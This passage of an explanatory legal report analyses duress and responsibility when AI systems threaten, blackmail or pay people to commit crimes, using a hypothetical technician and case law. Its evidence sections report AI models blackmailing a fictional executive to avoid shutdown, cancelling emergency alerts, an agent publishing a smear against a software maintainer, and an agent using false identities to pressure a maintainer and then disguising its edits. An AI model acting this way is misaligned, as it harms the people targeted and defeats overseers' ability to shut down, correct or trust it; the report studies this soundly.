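# People Threatened, Blackmailed or Paid by AI Systems: Duress, Payment and Responsibility

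## The cases to be judged and the terms needed

AI systems can write messages, move money and run other software, but they need people for some things, such as opening a locked cage or leaving a power switch alone. An AI system may get a person to do these things through threats, blackmail (a demand backed by a threat to reveal damaging information) or payment. In this report, a helper is a person who does something for an AI system. A coerced helper acts under a threat, and a paid helper acts for money. If a helper breaks the law, someone has to decide how much to blame the helper, who else is responsible, and what went wrong with the AI system.

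Courts have long dealt with people who broke the law because other people threatened them, but no court appears to have ruled on a plea based on a threat from an AI system. Most of the law below therefore comes from disputes between humans, and its application to AI systems is untested.

### One technician, four cases

A technician works the night shift alone at a data centre. The company has ordered the technician to switch off one server by 2 a.m. and to enter the time in a log. The company also uses an AI system to plan maintenance, and that system has access to email and to a payment account. It sends the technician a message asking them to leave the server running and to write in the log that it is off. The technician does both. No human told the AI system to make these requests.

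The four cases differ in what the technician stands to lose or gain.

- Case A. The AI system writes that people it has hired will injure the technician's daughter unless the technician does as asked.
- Case B. The AI system threatens to reveal an affair to the technician's spouse.
- Case C. The AI system makes no threat and offers $20,000.
- Case D. A month earlier, the AI system paid the technician $500 to photograph the labels on a rack of machines, which the site rules forbid. It now threatens to report that favour to the company unless the technician leaves the server on and falsifies the log.

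In a directed variant of case A, an engineer whose project will end when the server is switched off tells the AI system to keep the server running and to threaten the technician's family. The technician gets the same message, word for word, as in case A and has never heard of the engineer.

### The act and the state of mind

Most serious crimes consist of a prohibited act, which lawyers call the *actus reus*, and an accompanying state of mind, the *mens rea*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* illustrates this with theft. In English law, taking someone's property without consent is theft only if the taker acts dishonestly and intends the owner to lose it permanently.

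The false log entry fits this pattern. Under New Jersey's statute *Falsifying or tampering with records*, for example, the act is falsifying, destroying or concealing a record, and the state of mind is a purpose to deceive or injure someone. In all four cases, the technician writes a false entry so that the company will believe it.

It is less clear whether the technician commits a crime over the server, because the technician does nothing to it and criminal law punishes only some omissions. In the encyclopedia's example, a passer-by who lets a stranger drown in a shallow pond commits an offence in Paris but not in London. The technician could also lose the job for disobeying an employer's order without having committed a crime. The two requests therefore need separate treatment, and on these facts the technician is more likely to be prosecuted over the log.

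According to the textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), people under threat usually intend the result of their actions, because bringing it about is how they avoid the harm. Some courts have reasoned that such people "didn't really mean it", but the textbook calls this explanation "patently false" except in exceptional circumstances. If anything, the technician in case A wants the deception to work more than the technician in case C does, since the daughter's safety depends on it.

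The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, took the same view in 1975 in *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Lynch*. The case concerned a driver accused of aiding a murder. If he knew of the plan and intentionally drove the car to carry it out, he intended to help, "however great his reluctance". (The Lords later overruled *Lynch* on whether duress can be a defence to murder, which is a separate matter.)

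Physical force differs from a threat because it leaves the person no choice. Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2006), in a consultation paper on duress and necessity, gives the example of a storm that blows a car off course and into a pedestrian. Likewise, if an intruder seized the technician's hand and typed the entry with it, the technician would not have falsified anything. In case A, the technician does choose between breaking the law and risking the daughter's safety. According to the Commission, a defendant who pleads duress admits both the act and the state of mind, but claims to have acted under compulsion.

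The coerced helper needs a defence. Duress covers someone who broke the law because of a threat of death or serious injury, and necessity covers someone who broke it to prevent a greater harm.

### Justification and excuse

A defendant who pleads a justification argues that the act was right, or at least permitted, in the circumstances. A defendant who pleads an excuse accepts that the act was wrong but argues that someone else, or no one, should be blamed for it. Ferzan (2011) explains in *Justification and Excuse* that both arguments come after the defendant has admitted the offence or been found to have committed it.

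In the Irish Commission's example of necessity, a person breaks into a house to rescue elderly residents from a fire. Few people would say the rescuer should have stayed outside, so this is a natural case of justification. In the encyclopedia's example of duress, which is much harder, a gunman bursts into a woman's home and threatens to shoot her unless she shoots someone else. On the encyclopedia's analysis, shooting the victim would still be wrong, because the victim's right to life defeats her reasons for saving herself. She would have an excuse, because nobody could reasonably expect more of a person in her position. Under English law, she could not use that excuse as a defence to murder.

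The encyclopedia follows the legal philosopher John Gardner in arguing that a plea of duress does not deny responsibility, although many writers describe excuses as denials of responsibility. A defendant who pleads duress relies on having been able to respond to reasons, which a defendant who pleads insanity denies. She claims that she saw the danger, weighed it, and did what people could fairly expect of her. If Gardner is right, the technician in case A gains nothing by claiming to have panicked and stopped thinking, and would do better to show what they considered that night and why calling the police did not look safe.

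There is a decent argument that case A is a justification rather than an excuse, because a false log entry and a few more hours of running time weigh little against a serious injury to a child. But the technician does not know why the AI system is trying to keep the server on. The server may have been running routine billing jobs, or the company may have ordered the shutdown because the server was doing damage. If it was doing damage, the harm from leaving it on could outweigh the injury to the child.

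English law does not require the technician to show that the act was justified. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, states that the crucial question is whether a reasonable person would have acted in the same way, not whether the act was justified. The Irish Commission also provisionally recommended that duress remain an excuse. It is safer to treat case A as possibly excused, and to call it justified only if leaving the server on clearly did little harm.

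Whether the defence is a justification or an excuse may change nothing for the technician, since either leads to an acquittal, but it can matter a great deal to other people. Suppose that a colleague, whom nobody has threatened, lends the technician a password so that the false entry goes through. If the technician's act was justified, the colleague assisted a lawful act. If the technician merely has an excuse, that excuse is personal and the colleague may be guilty. The textbook section *Justification versus Excuse* makes the same contrast with a gun. Lending it to someone who kills in justified self-defence is no crime, but a court may convict a sane person who lends it to a killer acting under an insane delusion. In English law, according to the Crown Prosecution Service, a person who assists remains liable for the full offence even where the main offender has a defence of duress.

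The label also affects what a company should tell its staff beforehand. If compliance in case A is right, the company should instruct its technicians to comply. If it is wrong but excusable, the company should instruct them to raise the alarm and assure them that it will not punish anyone who gives in to a threat of this kind.

The argument for excusing coerced people goes back to Thomas Hobbes, whom *Understanding Criminal Law* quotes, though some writers have doubted that the law should excuse them at all. A person who faces death now for refusing and death later for obeying will obey to gain time, so the threat of punishment achieves nothing. The textbook adds that whoever made the threat is the one who needs restraining. In case A that would be the AI system, which the company can disconnect.

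Sir James Stephen, a Victorian judge, argued that threats should not excuse crime, because the law should forbid a crime most clearly when the temptation to commit it is strongest. He also thought that if threats were an excuse, criminals could give their agents immunity by threatening them, and the two could collude.

Stephen's worry about collusion applies fairly well to AI systems. A technician who took the $20,000 in case C could also ask the AI system to write a threat against the daughter, which would take seconds and make case C look like case A. This possibility is a reason to examine the records closely, but a weak reason to abolish the excuse, because abolishing it would also deny it to a technician whose daughter really was in danger.

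### Blame, punishment and AI failure

People discussing these events tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the helper is to blame, whether the law punishes the helper, and what kind of AI failure occurred.

Blame and punishment often go together, but the law can treat two people alike even when they deserve very different judgments. The technician in case B may deserve some sympathy, yet all the English authorities that recognise duress involve threats of death or serious injury, and a threat to expose an affair is neither.

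Courts can also reach different rulings on the same conduct, even though the blame the person deserves for it is the same. In *Attorney General v Whelan*, an Irish case of 1933 that the Law Reform Commission recounts, a man admitted receiving stolen money and said that an armed man had made him take it. The jury found that he had acted under threats of immediate death or serious violence. The trial judge treated this only as a reason for a lighter sentence, but the appeal court directed an acquittal.

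An acquittal does not prove that the helper was blameless. In England, once a defendant has produced enough evidence of duress, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Under model directions from the Judicial Commission of New South Wales, the accused is likewise entitled to a not guilty verdict if the prosecution cannot eliminate duress. A jury that thinks the helper may have acted under duress must therefore acquit. An employer deciding whether to keep the helper on might reasonably look at the same evidence again.

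A helper may also owe an explanation without deserving punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which criminal trials exist partly to call people to account. On that view, someone who stole under duress still has reason to explain the theft in court, even though nobody should punish her. The technician in case A is in a similar position.

Whether a case involves misuse or misalignment is a separate question. Misuse is harm that a person directs an AI system to cause. Misalignment is an AI system acting on aims that its developers or users did not intend. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish the two by who or what bears primary responsibility, and they warn that many risks fit no single category. On the facts so far, cases A to D look like misalignment, and the directed variant is misuse.

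That difference has no bearing on the technician's guilt, because in both case A and the directed variant the technician read the same words, feared the same injury and made the same false entry. Conversely, the same fault in the AI system could cause both case A and case C, although the technician who feared for a child and the technician who took $20,000 are in very different positions. An event is not misuse merely because a human carried out part of it, and here the technician followed the AI system's directions without giving it any.

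### The order in which to ask

Asking the questions in a fixed order helps, because an early answer can make later ones unnecessary. For example, in *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), a House of Lords case, the defendant said he had committed a burglary because a violent man had threatened his family. The trial judge gave the jury four questions about duress to answer in order. If the jurors were sure of an answer against the defendant at any stage, the defence failed and they went no further.

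For a case like the technician's, the questions are these:

1. What did the AI system actually do, and what do the messages, payments and system records show?
2. Which of the helper's acts were offences, and did the helper have the state of mind that each offence requires?
3. If there was a threat of death or serious injury, does it meet the other conditions for duress?
4. Does it matter that the threat came from an AI system? Where duress needs a human threatener, the helper may have to rely on necessity or on duress of circumstances, the English form of the defence in which the danger comes from the situation.
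5. If the threat was of something less than violence, as in cases B and D, does the law give it any weight?
6. Did the helper kill anyone, or put many lives at risk? Some defences stop there.
7. Did the helper take money, and did taking it expose the helper to the later threat, as in case D?
8. Who else must answer for the act, including the company, the developer of the AI system, anyone it hired and, in the directed variant, the engineer?
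9. Was the event misuse, misalignment or neither? The answer depends on what the AI system did and on who, if anyone, directed it. A verdict on the helper does not supply it.

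## What AI systems have done to threaten, blackmail and hire people

In tests, AI models have blackmailed fictional people many times. There is much less evidence about real people. In 2026 an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email and carry on a task over many steps) publicly attacked a software developer who had turned down its code. Another agent invented online identities to press a developer into accepting harmful code. A website also began to let software hire people for small jobs. The tests could help a judge decide whether the technician's story is possible, but not whether it happened.

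### The 2025 blackmail tests

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests of 16 AI models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model played "Alex", an agent that read a company's email and could send messages without human approval. The company and its staff were fictional.

In the main version, the model had standing instructions to serve American interests. The emails it read showed that the company was dropping that aim. A new executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut the model down that day and replace it with one that had the opposite goals. Other emails revealed that Johnson was having an extramarital affair, though nobody told the model to blackmail him.

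The researchers tried to make blackmail look like the only way for the model to protect its goal. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him.

In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 read the emails and listed five options, from accepting the shutdown to telling all the staff about the affair. It chose to email Johnson, hinting that it had information that could damage him and giving him seven minutes. In a similar test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to send evidence of the affair to Johnson's wife and the board, and added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." A court would have to infer a threat from the first message, whereas the second states both the threat and the demand.

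Anthropic ran the main version 100 times with each model. It also ran a version in which the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would have the same priorities but perform better. The table gives the share of runs in which each model blackmailed the executive.

| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
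| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

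Blackmail rates depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero when it had no goal to defend, while Claude Opus 4's hardly changed. A small addition to the main prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from zero to 12%. When the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the plan to replace the model, no model blackmailed anyone. Claude Opus 4's 96% rate therefore applies only to one situation, which the researchers had repeatedly adjusted to bring out bad behaviour in two Claude models, including Opus 4.

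When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to jeopardise human safety or use personal affairs as leverage, the model's blackmail rate in the main version of the test fell from 96% to 37%. An instruction forbidding threats would therefore not by itself prove that a company's AI system made none.

In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. Over 500 runs, it concluded that it was in a test 64.8% of the time and in real use 21.4% of the time. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. This suggests that a test can understate the danger if the model recognises that it is being tested. But the model itself classified the runs, and whatever led it to call a situation real may also have made it more likely to blackmail. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not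 reflect what drives its behaviour.

Some runs that did not count as blackmail were still harmful. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Johnson's wife about the affair in a message disguised as an automated security alert. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company. Neither message gave Johnson a way to keep the affair secret, so he had nothing to comply with.

The tests most resemble the technician's case B, in which the AI system threatens to reveal an affair. But the AI system in case B demands a false record, whereas Johnson had authority over the shutdown and could have cancelled it without breaking any law. The section on blackmail covers whether such a threat can ever excuse a crime.

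The study includes a more extreme test in which the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call for help. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%. Anthropic calls this scenario extremely contrived. The result has little bearing on duress because the model acts alone and does not use the danger to coerce anyone. Nothing in the study resembles case A, in which the AI system threatens violence.

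Even the ordinary blackmail test was artificial. It gave the model few choices and put the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails, which may have led the model to connect them. When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

### Why the models did it, and how newer models behave

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it to behave as they want. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) traces the blackmail mainly to a gap in the second stage. Almost all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas in the blackmail test it had an email account and a job to do.

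According to Kutasov and colleagues, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AI characters often do in stories, including science fiction. Two of their experiments support this. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI character was named Claude than when it had another name. And when the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

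If this explanation is right, an AI system could threaten someone without any settled wish to survive or to hurt anyone. That may matter for classifying the failure, but it would not reassure the technician, who can judge the threat only by the message.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test, compared with a blackmail rate of 96% for Claude Opus 4. The report dates from May 2026, so it does not cover Claude models released later.

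Results for other models in 2026 are mixed:

- *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper from June on prompting models to reason about ethics, includes a small repeat of the blackmail and corporate espionage tests, with 48 runs in all. The models refused to blackmail, although a length limit cut off some answers partway through the refusal.
- *SIGMA* (2026), a paper from October on a new training method, starts from a model that blackmailed in 92.3% of runs. The rate was 9.0% after training with the new method, and between 19% and 30% with three older methods.
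- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested ten models in 35 new workplace scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. The scenarios cover many kinds of misconduct, including deception and sabotage, so the scores are not blackmail rates.

A person who receives a threat in late 2026 may therefore be dealing with a model that would almost never blackmail in these tests, or with one that would do it readily. Before relying on any test result, a court would need to know which model the AI system was running and what instructions it had. Even then, a published result would be weak evidence of how a system behaves if its owner had since retrained it.

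### How far to trust a low rate

The blackmail test has been public since June 2025, so newer models' pretraining data may include descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose pretraining ended before the test was published. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes from the refusals it recorded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

Developers can also train a model on situations that closely resemble the test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A near-zero score is therefore better evidence of how Opus 4.5 behaves outside the test than of how Sonnet 4.5 does.

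The content of the training examples matters too. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system turning down similar temptations. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including one for blackmail, only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing reduced the rate to about 3%. So did a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI system advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations were quite unlike the tests, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations.

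A model may also stop blackmailing and still do other harm. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, a study from November, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained three versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, to follow written rules that included avoiding harm and being honest. They then ran a slightly modified form of Anthropic's tests, having removed, among other things, a line that called independence from the user a strength.

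None of the models blackmailed anyone, but two of the three trained versions took other harmful actions in 9.6% and 6.5% of runs, compared with 2.4% for the original model. Testing only for blackmail would not have revealed this increase. The third version did not differ clearly from the original. In the examples that Khursheed and colleagues print, the trained versions forward confidential documents to an outside address. The study used one small model, trained once on each set of rules, so the figures may not apply to larger models.

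Zhang and colleagues tried to make their scenarios harder to recognise as tests by having the model discover a threat to its position during routine office tasks, with no deadline. The near-zero result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in these conditions is more reassuring than another zero on the published test would be. But the offices were still simulated, and Kutasov and colleagues write that the 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 is "not a guarantee of safety".

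A low rate of blackmail in a test is fair evidence that a model will not blackmail people in situations much like the test, but it should carry little weight against a saved message in which the AI system makes a threat. A high rate would not prove that a system made a threat if the records show no trace of one.

### Pressure on real people

The earliest report of a threat outside a test is second-hand. In January 2026, *Rogue agents and shadow AI* (Bellan, 2026), an article on the news site TechCrunch, reported a story from Barmak Meftah, a partner at the investment firm Ballistic Ventures. Meftah said that when an employee tried to stop an AI agent from doing something, the agent searched the employee's inbox, found inappropriate emails and threatened to forward them to the board.

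If Meftah's account is accurate, this was real blackmail by an AI system, and close to case B. But he was describing someone else's experience, and his firm invests in cybersecurity, so he has a business interest in such dangers. A court would want the agent's message and the employee's own account. The story, as he told it, also doesn't include a demand that the employee break the law.

The case of Scott Shambaugh is much better documented. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and helps decide which changes go into it. The project requires a human who understands the code to vouch for each new contribution. In February 2026 he rejected a change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun.

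The agent then published an article attacking him by name. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent had looked into his past work and searched the internet for personal information. In the article, it accused him of prejudice against AI systems, blamed his decision on insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. He believes it was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

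The attack was not blackmail in the sense used here, although Shambaugh linked it to the danger of blackmail. The agent revealed no secret, and it published without offering to keep quiet if he changed his mind, so he had no threat to give in to. Accepting the code would not in itself have been a crime.

The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh's follow-up to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had set up the agent to find and fix faults in scientific software, and called the project a kind of "social experiment". The operator's replies to the agent were usually five to ten words long. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication,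 but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

The operator also shared a file that set out the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. Other instructions, in coarser words, were to be decent to people and not leak private information. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

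Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI system. As evidence that the agent acted on its own, he points out that it was active for 59 hours without a break and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have researched them. But the operator is anonymous, could have sent instructions at any time, and released no full record of their exchanges with the agent.

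These estimates come from one man, who was the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence on each side fairly. *Report 6894* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, is also cautious and keeps "allegedly" in its title. Whether the attack was misuse or misalignment depends largely on which of his three accounts is true.

The other well-documented case began as a test but reached real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had been running a hacking exercise in which agents had to solve a security puzzle. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. The institute disclosed its findings on 4 August, according to *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026).

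According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Alspach notes that OpenAI has indicated its model's two actions did not involve manipulating people.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

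Nobody had told the agent whether it could deceive people. The institute had deliberately given it open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the puzzle without breaking the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. AISI has not established when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and planned an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

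The incident shows that an agent can pick out a person whose approval it needs and try to influence them over time. The agent used deception and social pressure, but AISI describes no threat. If the maintainer had believed the false identities and approved the change, they would have helped without knowing what they were helping with, unlike the technician, who knows that the log entry is false.

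### Hiring people through RentAHuman

An AI system that can pay people has less need to threaten them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks that software cannot do. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by a lawyer who signed up as a worker, lists early tasks such as checking that a shop exists at a given address, holding up a sign for a photograph, and watering a tree that looks dry.

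An agent can search the workers' profiles by skill, location and price, or post a job and wait for people to apply. The post gives the task, the pay and the number of workers wanted. The platform holds the money in escrow until the job is complete, then releases it to the worker. The agent can do all this through a software connection, without a person filling in a form. People can also post jobs through the website.

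Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 jobs publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Of these, 99 (32.7%) had come through software connections. A person can use the same connections, so this does not prove that an AI system decided to post the jobs, but there are signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, and some posts gave workers an address for their results that only a program on the poster's own machine could read.

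Workers would find it hard to tell whether an AI system was behind a job, because the platform labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 jobs, including every job that had arrived through a software connection. A worker who later says they did not know might well be telling the truth.

The typical job paid $25 per worker, and more than a third paid under $10. Most were harmless, but Mehta and Deshkumar found six kinds of abuse:

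- creating accounts in bulk for someone else to use
- standing in for another person, for example in job interviews
- gathering information about places or people
- following or commenting on social media for pay
- helping with the one-time codes that protect accounts
- signing up to financial services to earn referral bonuses

The information-gathering jobs are the most relevant to the technician. An account using the name "Claude" asked for photographs with the location data left in. An automated system posted seven jobs that asked workers to call a public library and report what they learned. Another post asked someone to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face. The $500 photography job in case D would have looked ordinary on the site.

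Workers may also not know what such jobs are for. JURIST's commentator gives the hypothetical example of an agent trying to learn someone's daily movements. It pays one worker to note when a person leaves a building, a second to photograph another address, and a third to note which car is parked at a third address overnight. Each errand looks harmless, and no worker sees the whole plan. Nothing in the way the site works would prevent this. A hired worker's liability depends largely on what the worker knew, as the section on payment discusses.

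Very little of the work on offer seems to have been done. The 303 jobs had places for 12,049 workers. Mehta and Deshkumar report in one passage that 295 places, or about 2.4%, were filled, but in another they put the share at 0.8%. On either figure, more than 97% of the places were empty. Posters had marked 37 jobs as complete, but 35 of those showed no places filled.

One of the researchers tried a job that asked workers to follow an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters get the work done at the application stage and then disappear. If so, the platform's figures would miss some unpaid work. One trial is not enough to show how common this is.

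About 539,000 people had registered as workers on the platform by the time of the study, and by the summer it claimed more than 776,000. Some of the most suspicious jobs were popular. A job creating Google accounts in bulk drew 87 applications, and a request for help with one-time codes drew 79. Some applicants may not have understood what the job was for, and applying is not itself a crime. The figures also come from the site's first two weeks, when curiosity was high.

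### What is missing

None of these events involves a person who, like the technician in case A, committed a crime because an AI system threatened them. Meftah's story comes closest, but he described only a threat and no crime.

There is also little evidence about how people respond to threats from AI systems. In the blackmail tests, researchers measured how often a model sent a threat, but Kyle Johnson was fictional, so they could not observe whether a real person would give in or call the police. The maintainer in the AISI incident resisted, but we cannot infer from one person's refusal when faced with false identities what a parent would do after reading a threat against a child. The evidence on payment is somewhat better, because real people applied for doubtful jobs on RentAHuman.

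A plea of duress does not fail for lack of an earlier case. The technician would need evidence of this particular threat, and the 96% rate of a model from 2025 would not provide it. The useful evidence would be the message, the AI system's logs and standing instructions, and the payment records. Shambaugh never obtained a full set of such records, so he could only estimate whether a person had directed the attack on him. The technician is better placed because the company runs the AI system and can keep its records. The company should copy them before it disconnects the system.

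## Testing a plea of duress

Whether the technician in case A has a defence depends a good deal on which court hears the case. Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a draft for US states to adopt, sets out a fairly generous version of duress. English law has a much stricter one, which the House of Lords tightened in *Hasan*. Both were written with human threateners in mind. The analysis here assumes that an AI system can also count as a threatener, a question discussed in the next section.

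Hawaii State Legislature's *§702-231 Duress* follows the Code closely. It gives a defence to someone coerced by the use or threat of unlawful force against themselves or another person, if a person of reasonable firmness in the same situation could not have resisted. New York State Senate's *§ 40.00 Duress* is nearly identical, but the threatened force must be "imminent". No federal statute defines the defence, so US federal courts use a judge-made version that also requires an imminent threat.

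English courts ask two questions, which the Crown Prosecution Service takes from *R v Graham* (1982). The first is whether the defendant acted because of a reasonable belief that refusing would lead to death or serious injury. The second is whether a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing the defendant's characteristics, would have resisted the threat. *Hasan* added strict limits on timing, escape and earlier conduct. According to the Law Reform Commission, Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion in *Hasan*, favoured tightening the conditions for duress wherever there was a choice of policy.

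The tests depend on timing, so this version of case A gives times. The AI system's message reaches the technician at 21:00. The company wants the server off by 05:00. The AI system writes that people it has hired will injure the technician's daughter at her home unless, at 05:00, the server is still running and the log shows it as off. Police could reach the daughter in 20 minutes. The technician is alone and has a phone, but tells nobody and makes the false entry at 04:55.

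### How serious the threat is, and who is in danger

In England, only a threat of death or serious injury can support a plea of duress. The Crown Prosecution Service adds that serious psychological injury is not enough. Under the Model Penal Code, a threat of lesser violence can be enough if a person of reasonable firmness would have given in to it. Carolina Academic Press' textbook section *§ 23.08 Model Penal Code* (2022) explains that neither version of the defence covers threats to property or reputation.

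The word "injure" is therefore a problem for the technician in England, because it could mean a bruise or a fractured skull. Courts read threats in context, however. In *Brandford & Ors, R. v* (2016), the Court of Appeal considered the case of Olivia Brandford, an 18-year-old who carried heroin and crack cocaine to Portsmouth for her boyfriend. He had told her that if he failed to do what some people wanted, "it would not be nice for him". The judges accepted that this implied serious violence, because one of his associates had been murdered and he had been stabbed. The technician has no such history to point to, but if the AI system described the attack elsewhere in its message, that would remove the doubt about how serious an injury it meant.

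A threat to the daughter counts under both versions. English law covers threats to the defendant, close family and anyone for whose safety the defendant would reasonably feel responsible, while the Code covers threats to anyone. The difference could matter with an AI system, which can threaten a stranger as easily as a relative. If it threatened someone the technician had never met, the technician could still rely on the Code but would struggle to show the responsibility that English law requires.

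### Whether it was reasonable to believe the threat

The AI system may have hired nobody, or have no way to reach the daughter. In England, such a bluff does not defeat the defence, provided the technician believed the threat and had good reason to. The appeal in *R v Safi*, a case about the hijacking of an aircraft from Afghanistan, succeeded because the trial judge had confused whether a threat existed with whether the defendants reasonably believed in one.

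The leading American example of a threat to a distant family is *United States v. Contento-Pachon* (1984), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Juan Manuel Contento-Pachon, a taxi driver in Bogotá, said that a man called Jorge asked him to carry cocaine to the United States. When he refused, Jorge recited private details of his life and threatened to kill his wife and three-year-old child. Contento-Pachon swallowed 129 balloons of cocaine and flew to Los Angeles, where customs officers found them by X-ray. The trial judge would not let him argue duress. The appeal judges disagreed, partly because Jorge had learned the family's names and address, which made the threat credible.

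That inference is weaker when the threat comes from an AI system. A system that reads company email could find the daughter's name and school in seconds, so knowing them is little evidence that anyone is outside her house. Evidence of a payment to a hired person would be much stronger. A photograph of the house taken that evening would also help, even if it later proved fake, because the test is what the technician could reasonably believe at the time.

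The technician in case A knows that the system has a payment account. Websites such as RentAHuman make it plausible that an AI system could hire someone, although most of the jobs posted there in its first weeks went unfilled. Hiring someone to take a photograph is also very different from hiring someone to hurt a child. A jury could reasonably decide either way on the message alone.

It should not matter that the technician never saw or spoke to the people who would carry out the attack. The trial judge in Brandford thought that duress had to rest on first-hand experience of the threat. The Court of Appeal rejected this, giving the example of a messenger who passes on a threat from a crime boss. It added that the more indirect the threat, the harder the defence usually is to establish.

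### Whether the threat caused the crime

English courts also require that the threatener demanded the crime. The Crown Prosecution Service cites *R v Cole*, in which a man robbed building societies to repay a loan shark who had threatened him and his girlfriend. He could not plead duress because the loan shark had demanded money, not robberies. The Code has no such rule. According to Carolina Academic Press, its defence can cover a crime that nobody ordered if unlawful force caused the person to commit it.

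The technician easily meets this requirement, because the AI system asked for the exact entry that the technician made. *Excuse*, an encyclopedia article on duress, mentions a similar case in which a chiropractor said that a gangster had threatened to kill him unless he filed false medical claims. If the technician had also sold customer data to pay for a hotel where the daughter could hide, the English defence would not cover the sale.

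Written records are especially useful on this point because they show what the AI system demanded and whether the demand came before the crime. If the technician had made the false entry at 20:40, twenty minutes before the threat arrived, the defence would fail in every jurisdiction.

People can also have more than one motive. Brandford's trial judge thought that someone acting for love could not also be acting under duress, but the Court of Appeal said that a person could act from both fear and affection. By the same reasoning, a technician who received both the threat and $20,000 would not automatically lose the defence, but the money would give the prosecution another explanation for the crime.

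### How soon the harm would come

The Code and English law differ most on timing. Under the Code, the threatened harm need not be imminent, so a threat to attack the daughter next week could count. In England, the defendant must reasonably expect the harm to follow "immediately or almost immediately" after a refusal. Otherwise, Lord Bingham said in *Hasan*, there is little doubt that the defendant could have gone to the police or found some other way out.

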